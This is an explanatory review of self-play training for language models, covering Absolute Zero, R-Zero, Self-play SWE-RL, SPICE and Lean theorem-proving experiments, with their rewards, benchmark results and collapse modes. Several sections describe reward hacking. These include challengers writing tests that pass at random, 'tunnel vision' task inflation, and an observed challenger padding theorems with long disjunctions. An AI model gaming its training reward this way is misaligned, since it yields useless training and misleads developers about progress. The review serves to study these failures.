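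That is 3 attempts when p is 0.5, about 10 when p is 0.1, and about 100 when p is 0.01. A good challenger would avoid much of this waste by writing tasks of suitable difficulty.

### Absolute Zero: tasks that a computer can check

In Absolute Zero, a system by Zhao and colleagues, the model writes a program and an input for each task, and a Python executor runs the program on that input to get the output. The three types of task differ in whether the program, the input or the output is hidden.

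A program that averages a list returns the output 3 for the input [2, 4]. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. The executor accepts any such input, so [1, 5] is as good as [2, 4]. In an induction task, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short description, and has to write the program. The executor then checks this program on examples the solver has not seen, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising the visible ones.

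Before a task enters training, the executor checks that its program runs without an error and returns an output. An averaging program that crashes on an empty list would fail this check if the challenger paired it with that input. The executor also rejects programs that use certain risky software packages, and runs each program twice to check that the output is the same. The only example the researchers supplied at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model did not need it.

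If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the challenger's reward for a valid task is

0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

PAIRED's formula would give the same number if the solver were its own antagonist. If any attempt succeeds, the solver's best score is 1 and its average score is s, so the difference, or regret, is 1 − s. If every attempt fails, both scores are 0 and so is the regret.

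Unlike GRPO, Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, which gives six averages in total. A deduction task that the solver always gets right can still affect training, because the rewards for those answers are above the average for deduction tasks. But the update only reinforces what the solver already does reliably, and the task provides no failures to learn from.

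### R-Zero: agreement in place of a verifier

A code executor cannot check most questions written in ordinary language. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore used the solver's agreement with itself as a substitute. Their challenger and solver start as copies of the same base model but train separately and in turn. The challenger writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the system treats as correct. If q is the share of answers that match it, the challenger earns

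1 − 2 |q − ½|

The reward peaks at 1 when half of the answers agree and falls to 0 when all of them do. To penalize repetition by the challenger, the researchers group questions with similar wording and subtract each group's share of the batch from the reward for every question in it. A question in a group that makes up an eighth of the batch loses 0.125.

After a few updates to the challenger, R-Zero has it write 8,000 questions. The data gate keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The lower limit also helps with quality, since widely scattered answers often mean the question is ambiguous or has no sensible answer. The solver then trains on the remaining questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

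Huang and colleagues justify the 50 per cent target with a result from earlier research. It states that the distance between the current solver and an ideal one, measured by KL divergence, is at least

q(1 − q) / (2β²)

where β is a fixed setting and q stands for the solver's chance of success. This expression is largest when q is one half. However, it is only a lower bound, so the distance could be greater on a question that the solver answers correctly one time in ten.

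A bigger gap in the argument is that the solver's most common answer can be wrong. Suppose five of the solver's ten answers to a question are 12, three are 15 and two are 18. The challenger earns the maximum reward and the solver trains towards 12, even if the right answer is 15. To see how often this happened, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer samples of 200 questions and treated its answers as correct. The pseudo-labels matched them for 79 per cent of questions in the first round and 63 per cent in the third, as the questions became harder. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because its executor computes the answer independently of the solver, but it can only pose questions about programs.

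Other systems try to combine the strengths of both. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SPICE, whose challenger writes questions about documents and takes the correct answers from the text. SPICE rewards the challenger most when about half of the attempts to answer a question succeed. The questions can be on any subject the documents cover, but the method depends on people having written those documents.

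### Which solve rate pays the challenger best?

Self-play SWE-RL, the program-repair system of Wei and colleagues, adapts Absolute Zero's reward. Its challenger loses a full point if a bug fails the automatic checks. These require, for example, that the bug breaks tests that passed before and that every file it changes contributes to the failure. For a valid bug, the reward depends on the solve rate s:

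−0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise

The three systems give quite different rewards for the same results. For R-Zero, the first column of the table shows the share of answers that match the most common one, and the reward excludes any penalty for repetition.

| Share of attempts that succeed (or agree) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-play SWE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | cannot occur | −0.80 |
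| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |

Judging by the table, the challenger in Self-play SWE-RL should make its bugs as hard as possible without making them impossible. But it cannot target that difficulty precisely, because the system estimates the solve rate from only eight attempts. If the solver has a 5 per cent chance of repairing a bug on each attempt, all eight will fail about two times in three, and the challenger will then lose 0.8.

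The expected reward takes this risk into account. Let p be the true chance that an attempt succeeds. The formula 1 − 1.8s already gives −0.8 when s is 1, so the only exception is at zero, where the reward is −0.8 instead of 1. That is a drop of 1.8, and it happens with probability (1 − p)^8. The average of s is p, so

expected reward = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)^8

| True chance of success, p | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
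|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | almost 0% | −0.35 |

The expected reward is highest where its slope is zero. This happens when (1 − p)^7 = 1/8, so p is about 0.26. Wei and colleagues, reading from a graph, put the best value at around 0.2. The challenger therefore does best with bugs that the solver repairs about one time in four or five.

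The size of the penalty does not affect this target. If the system makes G attempts and the penalty is α instead of 0.8, the expected reward is

1 − (1 + α) [p + (1 − p)^G]

and the best p is 1 − G^(−1/(G − 1)), whatever the value of α. Absolute Zero's reward is the case where α is zero, so with eight attempts it would have the same target. The number of attempts matters much more. With 16 attempts the best solve rate falls to about 0.17, and with 64 to about 0.06, because the challenger can risk harder tasks when the solver has more chances to succeed. The difficulty of the curriculum therefore depends partly on how much computing the developers spend on each task.

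It is unclear how much adjusting difficulty this way helps. Wei and colleagues also trained a version whose challenger received 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one, with no reward for difficulty. It performed almost as well as the full system. They suspect that a single noisy number carries too little information about what makes a bug hard. The same model was also learning to repair bugs, so the challenger changed along with the solver even without this feedback.

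In R-Zero, most of the benefit of training the challenger seems to come from keeping its questions varied, with the reward for difficulty adding little by itself. An untrained challenger produced only about a third of the full system's improvement in mathematics. When Huang and colleagues trained the challenger without the penalty for repetition, the solver's average score was 45.8, compared with 45.0 with an untrained challenger and between 49 and 50 with the full system.

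### Why this is not a zero-sum game

The challenger and solver in Self-play SWE-RL play a nearly zero-sum game. The solver earns 1 for a repair that passes all the tests and −1 for any other, so if a fraction s of its attempts succeed, its average reward is 2s − 1. When some attempts succeed and some fail, the challenger earns 1 − 1.8s, so the two rewards add up to only 0.2s. For instance, if a quarter of the attempts succeed, the solver averages −0.5 and the challenger earns 0.55. The main exception is a bug that the solver never repairs, for which the solver gets −1 and the challenger gets −0.8.

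This shared loss discourages impossible bugs, but it also breaks the link with the minimax theorem. In Go, a player can beat a strong opponent only by playing good moves, so pursuing reward largely means pursuing skill. The challenger's reward, by contrast, depends on how often the solver succeeds and whether the bug passes the checks. If the solver repairs two bugs equally often, one that teaches it to handle empty lists earns no more than one that hides an arbitrary change in an obscure file. Wei and colleagues point out that a challenger with enough freedom over the tests could make them pass at random with the ideal probability and earn the highest possible reward while teaching the solver nothing.

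Measuring difficulty more carefully does not solve this problem. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) replaces R-Zero's reward with one based on disagreement among several solvers, to steer the challenger towards harder questions. But solvers can also give different answers to a pointless question. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which trains a model to use tools for answering questions about images, argues that R-Zero's reward measures only the solver's uncertainty. A question that makes the solver uncertain may not require a tool, or may not improve the solver's use of one.

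People therefore still strongly influence whether the tasks are worth learning. R-Zero instructs the challenger to act as an expert who sets competition mathematics problems, and to aim for questions that fewer than 30 per cent of advanced high-school students could solve. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the challenger's tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents, and keeping its behaviour close to its original instructions. They advise stopping well before the challenger discovers the strategy that earns it the most reward, whereas in a zero-sum game they would want self-play to explore the consequences of the rules as fully as possible.

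## Does self-play beat human-written tasks where answers can be checked?

A challenger can earn its full reward with tasks that teach the solver nothing, so self-play rewards do not show whether the tasks are useful. A better check is to train one copy of a model on tasks it makes itself and another on tasks people wrote, then give both the same test. Wei and colleagues did this for software repair with Self-play SWE-RL. Their comparison is the most direct so far, because most other studies compare a self-play model with its own starting point or other self-play methods.

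### A head-to-head test in software repair

Both copies started from a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. They trained in the same sandboxes, each containing a code repository and the software needed to run it. Wei and colleagues also gave the baseline copy the usual human material: issue descriptions, tests and the scripts to run them. The self-play copy got only the sandboxes.

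The challenger has to produce the missing material itself. For each bug it submits five files, which together make up what Wei and colleagues call a bug artifact. In a repository that includes the averaging function, these might be:

1. a list of existing test files that cover the function
2. a script that runs those tests
3. a short program that turns the test output into a list of passes and failures
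4. a patch (a file of code changes) that deletes the lines handling empty lists
5. a second patch that deletes the test for empty lists, so that the remaining tests miss the bug

The files then go through automatic checks for consistency. The bug must break a minimum number of tests, and the weakened tests must hide at least some of those failures. Every changed file must also contribute to the failures, so the challenger can't pad a simple bug with irrelevant edits.

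The solver gets a standard request to make the damaged code pass the original tests. Before grading the repair, the system restores the original test files, so the solver cannot succeed by editing them. A failed repair can become a new task. For instance, if the solver makes the function return zero for every list, a later attempt may start from that code, with more to fix. Wei and colleagues allow only one layer of failed repair, because further layers would be more likely to overlap with existing bugs.

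Over 150 training steps, or about 2.5 billion tokens, self-play raised the model's success rate on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified by 10.4 percentage points. The gain was 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public problems in the style of company software. The self-play copy stayed ahead of the baseline on both benchmarks throughout training.

Self-play's lead over human-written tasks is much less certain than its gain over the starting model. Wei and colleagues plot the lead as the gap between two curves but do not state its size in the text. They put the standard error of paired comparisons on SWE-bench Verified at around 2 points, about a fifth of the 10.4-point gain over the starting model. If the two trained copies were equally good, chance would put self-play 2 or more points ahead about one time in six, so a lead at a single checkpoint would need to be around 4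 points to be convincing. Leading at every checkpoint adds less evidence than it seems to, because each checkpoint has most of the same abilities as the one before. The agreement between two benchmarks is more persuasive.

Both benchmarks also favoured the baseline because they describe problems in ordinary English, as its training tasks did, while the self-play copy was trained only on requests built from tests. On the other hand, the baseline had a fixed set of human tasks, whereas the self-play copy could keep making new bugs in the same repositories. The experiment therefore suggests that self-play on a set of repositories can improve a model more than training on one existing collection of human tasks from them. Showing that a self-made task is more useful for training than a human one would require comparing equal numbers of each.

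Wei and colleagues tried to have the model write issue descriptions in English, as people do, but the descriptions copied the tests, made little sense or repeated the same patterns. The fixed request avoids these problems but doesn't teach the model how users describe what they want.

### How much does the competition contribute?

Wei and colleagues tested the parts of the system by removing or changing them one at a time and averaging the results over all 1,231 benchmark problems. Training only the challenger made the model worse. Training only the solver, on valid and solvable bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, worked less well than full self-play. The researchers argue that full self-play did better because the supply of bugs keeps changing and because the model learns from writing bugs, which requires it to find working tests and break the code in a meaningful way. The experiment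 cannot separate these explanations because the solver-only run lacked both.

The reward for difficult bugs, the most adversarial part of the system, made almost no difference. Absolute Zero shows a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 39.8 to 46.8 with full training, and to 45.4 when they left the challenger untrained. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from practice on tasks that the model wrote without being rewarded for writing them well.

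The challenger's instructions mattered more in Self-play SWE-RL. Simply asking for bugs worked worst, because the model tended to make trivial changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. A prompt to remove large pieces of code while keeping the project runnable made the solver rebuild missing functions and gave better results. The best version randomly used either that prompt or one telling the challenger to undo past changes, such as bug fixes, from the repository's history.

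When the challenger undoes a programmer's fix, it brings back a bug that people once made and fixed. The self-play copy never saw the original bug report, but the most effective tasks still came partly from records of human repairs. The variety of human code also seems to matter. Wei and colleagues trained on just 23 repositories that the benchmarks draw on, using versions older than any test problem. This did no better than training on a larger number of unrelated repositories.

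These results suggest that competition plays a minor role. Most of the benefit seems to come from a large supply of new practice tasks with reliable marking, which the model can produce without competing strongly against itself.

### Smaller gains in other experiments

Two groups have since run Self-play SWE-RL as a baseline for their own methods, and both found smaller improvements than Wei and colleagues did. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model for three rounds, with 12,000 self-made tasks in each. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, built their own version of Self-play SWE-RL on a 30-billion-parameter coding model.

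| Experiment | Starting model | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Code World Model, 32B | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B | – | 1.4 |

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so the later figures may understate what self-play can do. The starting models also differ. Wei and colleagues chose a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, which probably left more room for improvement. Still, the gains vary too widely to expect 10 points from a new model. Self-play SWE-RL started at 42.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and levelled off at 48.0 when Xiao and colleagues continued for two more rounds. They attribute the slowdown partly to using the same repositories throughout.

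In a rough comparison, the self-play model from Liang and colleagues did worse than a model trained on human tasks. It resolved 29.1 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro, while the other model, trained from the same starting model, resolved 31.1 per cent. The second model comes from *SWE-MeM* (2026), which took its tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-ReBench, two collections built from real software issues. But *SWE-MeM* also taught the model to manage its memory during long jobs, so the 2-point gap does not isolate the effect of the tasks. Both scores also varied by more than a point between evaluation runs.

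Progress may have been slow because most of the self-made bugs were either too hard or too easy for the solver. Liang and colleagues gave it four attempts at each of 63 bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 of them and passed every attempt on 3, so 79 per cent of the bugs produced no useful comparison for GRPO. A stronger model repaired 17 of the 47 at least once. After brief training on some of the stronger model's repairs, the solver sometimes succeeded on three out of five bugs that it had always failed to fix before.

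Their own system alternates such demonstrations with self-play and reached 31.7 per cent. A model produces the demonstrations instead of a programmer, but a solver may still need examples before practice can help it. Simply adding the demonstrations to Self-play SWE-RL raised its score from 29.1 to 29.9, so the choice of which bugs to demonstrate and which to leave for practice also appears to matter.

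### Adding a few realistic bugs

Test results cannot show whether a challenger's bugs resemble the ones programmers meet. To measure the effect, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, built a benchmark with the same programming tasks and tests but bugs from four sources. For one set, people introduced bugs into correct programs. For another, they edited faulty code written by a model. The other two sets are unedited mistakes by two language models.

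Plain self-play raised the average repair rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 25.8 to 29.1 per cent. The model got better at repairing the realistic bugs early in training and then got worse, most clearly on the ones people had worked on. Choi and colleagues then added 900 reference bugs, drawn equally from the four sources. The solver practised on some of them directly, and the challenger earned extra reward when its own bugs resembled them. The average rose to 36.1 per cent.

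Self-play was still needed alongside the reference bugs. When the researchers mixed the same bugs into the solver's training but froze the challenger, the average was only 27.9 per cent. Some of the references' benefit came without human work, since references made up only of model mistakes produced an average of 32.0 per cent, compared with 34.4 per cent for human bugs alone. As few as 50 mixed references helped, which suggests that a developer might use self-play to get much more out of a small human collection.

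The experiment uses short Python functions with bugs that annotators inserted on purpose, so it is a simplified version of real debugging. It does show a weakness in replacing people with tests alone. A test can confirm that the averaging function is broken, but not that a programmer would ever have broken it that way.

### Absolute Zero against human question sets

The strongest claim for self-play in mathematics and short programming problems comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their best 7-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero, which used no human-curated questions, averaged 50.4 across coding and mathematics benchmarks. They compared it with models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on such questions. The best of these, Open-Reasoner-Zero, averaged 48.6 after training on 57,000 questions.

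However, Absolute Zero's best version started from a model specialised in code, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from a general one. The results are more mixed when comparing runs that share a starting model.

| Starting model | Score before training | Best run on human-curated questions | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
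| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Self-play clearly beats human data when training starts from the coding model, and loses by a small margin when it starts from the other two. Part of its advantage comes from averaging the coding and mathematics scores. The human-data model that averaged 44.3 had trained only on coding questions. It scored 60.0 in coding, close to Absolute Zero's 61.6, but only 28.5 in mathematics, against 39.1. PRIME-Zero, which started from the same coding model, trained on 484,000 curated examples and reached 45.8 in mathematics, though its coding score fell to 37.2. A developer interested only in mathematics would therefore have done better with human questions.

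Absolute Zero's breadth is still an important result. Practice on self-made programs raised the general model's mathematics score by 10.9 points and the coding model's by 15.2, while models trained on human coding questions improved in mathematics by an average of only 0.65 points. Absolute Zero's mix of task types may be one reason. When Zhao and colleagues restricted training to predicting program outputs, the mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 32.0.

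The gains also depended on what the model already knew. In the coding family, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. This is encouraging for self-play with larger models, but it also means the method works best on models that have already learned the most from human text in pretraining.

R-Zero, which relies on the solver's most common answer instead of a verifier, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning, according to Huang and colleagues. These gains are measured against the model before R-Zero training, so they do not show how training on human-written questions would have compared. When Xiao and colleagues adapted R-Zero to software repair, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.6 to 43.2 per cent in the first round, then fell to 41.8 by the third. The final score was only four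 issues out of 500 below the starting score, but there was no sign of lasting progress. Absolute Zero, which the same researchers also adapted, finished at 44.4 per cent.

### What a closed loop cannot learn

A challenger and a solver that share the same knowledge can practise using it, but they cannot discover facts missing from it. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a certain compound melts at 80 degrees. As challenger, it can write a question about the melting point, and as solver it can answer 80 every time. The matching answers then appear to confirm the mistake, and more practice will not correct it. A Python executor cannot help unless somebody has given it the data.

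*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with such closed loops. Errors in the questions and answers compound as the model trains on them, and a challenger with only the same information as the solver struggles to produce new questions. The challenger in *SPICE* therefore works from documents that the solver isn't given, so the solver has to answer from memory and reasoning.

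The argument is strongest for facts about the world. Self-play cannot reveal a melting point or a company's coding conventions, because they don't follow from anything in the training loop. In Go, by contrast, the rules already determine the consequences of every move. Much of mathematics is similar, since a model may know the definitions without having worked out what follows from them. In both cases, self-play can turn latent knowledge into usable skill.

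Documents bring outside information into self-play, but the solver still learns from them indirectly. Its only feedback is whether its answer was right, so it cannot learn a fact that it never guesses. Multiple-choice questions, which SPICE uses alongside open ones, make a lucky guess more likely. Ordinary pretraining on the document would teach its contents more directly. SPICE probably helps mainly by producing varied questions with trustworthy answers, which can train reasoning in subjects where no program could check the result.

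Liu and colleagues used 20,000 documents to raise the average scores of four base models on mathematics and general reasoning by 5.7 to 11.9 points. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 35.8 to 44.9. All four models scored higher than they did with R-Zero or Absolute Zero. They also scored higher than with questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter challenger, so using a stronger model to write the questions was not enough to match these results.

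To check that both roles were improving, the researchers paired later versions of each with an early version of the other. The early solver's success rate fell from 55 per cent to 35 per cent against later challengers, while later solvers raised the success rate against the early challenger from 55 per cent to 85 per cent. So self-play was producing both harder questions and a better solver. But these comparisons all involve machine-made questions, so they leave open whether training with SPICE would beat training on a good set of human-written questions.

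*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Its challenger writes a complete interactive environment as a Python program. For a word-guessing game, the program would include the hidden word, the feedback after each guess and the rule for winning. The challenger also writes a hint, and it gets a larger reward when the hint makes a large difference to the solver's score, which indicates that the task is possible but not yet easy. It draws ideas from pretraining documents and keeps a memory of earlier environments.

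A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the strongest baseline with a fixed set of environments, across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. The baselines included RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-engineered environments whose difficulty adjusts to the model. This is good evidence that, outside software repair, self-made tasks can compete with tasks that took people substantial effort to build. But SPADE also used human work, because its challenger had access to documents that people had already written for other reasons.

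### What laboratories still buy

Leading laboratories would have little reason to pay for training environments if self-made tasks were already a full substitute. In the SPADE paper, Liu and colleagues cite press reports that major laboratories were considering budgets of more than $1 billion a year for these environments, and that start-ups supplying them had raised hundreds of millions of dollars. This is second-hand evidence about plans, and suppliers can use language models to write much of an environment. Still, the spending suggests that laboratories regard good tasks and reliable marking as scarce.

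It is also compatible with self-play's successes. A company might buy an environment once and have a challenger produce thousands of tasks inside it, much as Self-play SWE-RL does with a repository. People would then write fewer tasks and spend more time building environments and the tests that check the models' work.

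## Why does self-play between models stall or collapse?

Long self-play training made Go programs superhuman, but self-play between language models usually helps the solver for a few rounds, then stops helping or makes it worse. One reason is that a more capable challenger may be better at earning its reward without setting useful tasks.

### How a challenger can win without teaching anything

The challenger's simplest strategy is to write a test that passes at random. In Self-play SWE-RL, the challenger does best when about a quarter of repairs succeed. Wei and colleagues show in an appendix that its test could therefore pass whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.26, regardless of what the solver has learned.

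Simple rules do not prevent this. If the system requires a test to give the same result every time, the challenger can compute the "random" number from the text of the solver's code. Identical code then always gets the same result, but each new repair still passes or fails by chance. If the original program has to pass, the test can make an exception for it. Self-play SWE-RL accepts only test files that already exist, but a challenger could put the random failure into the program and scramble the rest of the code until the solver cannot find it, which would make changing nothing the solver's best option.

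Wei and colleagues call a second strategy "tunnel vision". The challenger picks one kind of task and makes it longer as the solver improves, so the solver gets steadily better at that task and practises nothing else. For instance, the challenger could ask for products of longer and longer numbers, or chain tasks together. If the solver completes a single step 80 per cent of the time, it will complete six in a row about 26 per cent of the time. If practice raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, the challenger can keep the overall success rate about the same by asking for 26 steps. Every task is possible and a Python executor could mark it correctly, so this strategy would work in Absolute Zero too.

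Both strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that even a superintelligent challenger might miss the first if it did not know how its training worked. Changing the reward formula would not remove the problem, because any reward that peaks at an intermediate solve rate gives the challenger a rate to aim for. They therefore want to limit the self-play. A challenger that stays close to its original instructions can still learn to pass the automatic checks and roughly judge difficulty. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the training keeps drawing on language that people currently use.

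### The filter that decides whether training survives

Self-play can also fail with an ordinary challenger. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Absolute Zero's deduction task, in which the solver predicts a program's output. They varied the data gate and the rewards for both roles.

As in Absolute Zero, the strict gate admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output when run twice. With the gate off, every readable task entered training. The solver earned its reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other attempts. Under the agreement reward, an answer shared by 10 of the solver's 16 attempts earned 10/16. The challenger earned 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output the challenger had claimed.

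The researchers then repeated the experiment in a small artificial programming language. The table gives the accuracy in both.

| Solver's reward | Challenger's reference answer | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | Strict | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | True output | Strict | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | Its own claim | Strict | 0.67 | 0.60 |
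| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| True output | Its own claim | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Agreement | Its own claim | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model improved greatly with the gate, even when neither role's reward used the true output. It lost nearly all of its initial ability without the gate, even when the solver's reward came from the true output.

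The agreement reward fails because, as with R-Zero's pseudo-labels, the solver can give the same wrong answer in most of its attempts. Suppose a Python program prints −7 // 2, which divides and rounds down to −4. If ten of the solver's sixteen attempts give −3 and the other six give −4, each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.625 and each right one 0.375, so training makes −3 more likely. Once all sixteen attempts give −3, each gets the full reward of 1. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from, so nothing corrects the mistake. In both ungated Python runs with this reward, the gap between agreement and accuracy reached about 1, the largest possible, within roughly 200 training steps.

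Pu and colleagues found that bad tasks earn high rewards and so do harm, because a solver that has settled into false agreement agrees most easily on ambiguous tasks. The strict gate doesn't show the solver that −4 is right, but it may work because correct answers to a clean program are all the same, while wrong answers tend to differ.

Self-play fails differently when the solver is rewarded for predicting a program's true output. Without a gate, the challenger began to write Python programs whose outputs changed from run to run. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time. The recorded "true" output is then only one of several possibilities, so the solver cannot learn to predict it.

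This cannot happen in the artificial language, which has fifteen operations on whole numbers and gives every valid expression exactly one output. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy in this language, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse, so the false agreement does not depend on quirks of Python. Rewarding true outputs did prevent collapse when the language ruled out ambiguous tasks, which qualifies the paper's claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate. The improvements in this language are less certain than those in Python, because the test had only 150 expressions and chance alone could easily move a score by 4 points.

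In Python, with the solver rewarded for agreement and the gate off, a better-informed challenger made the collapse faster. The solver reached false agreement sooner when the challenger was scored against true outputs than when it was scored against its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the better-informed challenger wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converged more quickly. Cleaner programs can't be the whole explanation, because the strict gate admitted only clean programs, and the same pair of rewards reached 0.67 with it. In the artificial language, the run with the better-informed challenger also ended with higher accuracy than the other run.

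### What happens when the gate leaks

The researchers next let through a fixed share of the tasks that failed the gate's check, in runs where neither role's reward used the true output. With a 5 per cent leak, the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on test programs fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20 per cent leak, but fell to 0.004 with a 40 per cent leak.

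A developer could easily have missed this collapse, because on a broader mix of tests the model with the 40 per cent leak averaged 0.329, slightly above its starting score of 0.313. The average fell below the starting score only when the leak reached 70 per cent.

Loosening the gate later in training did not help either. After 150 steps with a strict gate, the researchers introduced a 5 per cent leak. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict gate. Oddly, the same leak did little harm when it was present from the start. The exact thresholds may therefore vary widely between runs, although the strict gate gave the best results in every comparison.

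The strict gate prevented collapse, but learning still stopped. In the run with true rewards for both roles, the model improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly as it repeated old tasks. After about 440 steps it stopped improving. Late in the strictly gated run without true rewards, fewer than 1 per cent of the challenger's proposals entered training, mainly because few were of suitable difficulty for the solver. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks.

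### Valid theorems that teach very little

A gate like this one checks whether a task has a definite answer, but not whether the task is worth doing. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied that problem in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a program can check every step. They chose 3,323 theorems and ran self-play for much longer than earlier experiments had, to see how many the solver could eventually prove.

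Their system has three roles, which all start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. In each round, the solver attempts every theorem eight times. For each theorem it has never proved, the challenger writes a related but simpler one for it to practise on. A third role, the Guide, scores the new theorem, and the challenger's reward is

difficulty score × Guide score

The difficulty score is zero if the solver never proves the new theorem, or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 minus the solve rate. The Guide score is

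relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the unsolved theorem runs from 0 to 5 and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

A theorem with a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions gets a Guide score of 7. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the difficulty score is 0.75 and the reward is 7 × 0.75 = 5.25, before the system rescales the batch. A theorem whose conclusion lists several unrelated alternatives gets no reward, even if its solve rate is ideal.

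When the researchers removed the Guide, the challenger began to write that kind of theorem. After about 4 million attempted proofs, it increasingly produced long disjunctions, statements of the form "A or B or C". A disjunction is true if any of its parts is true, so a challenger can add parts to make a theorem more awkward without making it false. The share of new theorems with such conclusions rose to more than 80 per cent, compared with under 10 per cent of the original 3,323, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long as the originals. The solver had more provable theorems to practise on than in the full system, but it proved fewer of the original ones.

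These theorems resemble the ones a tunnel-vision challenger would set, although nobody designed the challenger to look for loopholes. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such failures. The rules of a game define the legal moves and the objective, but a challenger writing questions in ordinary language can earn its reward without having learned what makes a question hard. Even Lean's strict rules did not prevent the problem, since they define what counts as a proof but not which theorems are interesting.

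### How much did the Guide help?

Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the number of theorems each method proved during training to estimate where it would level off. The estimated ceiling for the full system was 7 per cent higher than for plain reinforcement learning on the original theorems. After 8 million attempts, self-play had proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 original theorems that plain reinforcement learning failed to prove in 4 million.

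The Guide accounts for only part of this advantage. The estimated ceiling was 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the curves, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. Basing new theorems on unsolved ones mattered more. When the researchers removed both this feature and the Guide, the challenger still wrote plenty of hard theorems, but the solver did no better than with plain reinforcement learning.

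After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts at each. This is striking for such a small model, but the comparison favors it, because it had trained on these theorems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, with one success enough to count. The result shows that self-play can solve more of a chosen set of problems, which is useful in mathematics, but not that the small model had become better than the large one at proving theorems in general.

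People also contributed to the curriculum. Most of the original theorems were Lean translations of existing mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level. The researchers developed the Guide's scoring rules by reading the challenger's theorems during a long trial run and adding penalties for the flaws they found. They expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns during training, because the most useful practice theorems will change as the solver improves.

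### Why not simply stop training the challenger?

Freezing the challenger prevents it from learning to exploit its reward. When Bailey and colleagues also tried this, the solver did better than with plain reinforcement learning but worse than with a challenger that trained without the Guide. The solver soon mastered the range of theorems that the frozen challenger could write, which left it fewer to practise on. *Skill Self-Play* (2026), which trained a different 4-billion-parameter model, found a similar drop in performance. Freezing its challenger lowered the overall score by 2.1 points, and also freezing the copy of the solver that estimated difficulty lowered it by 3.2.

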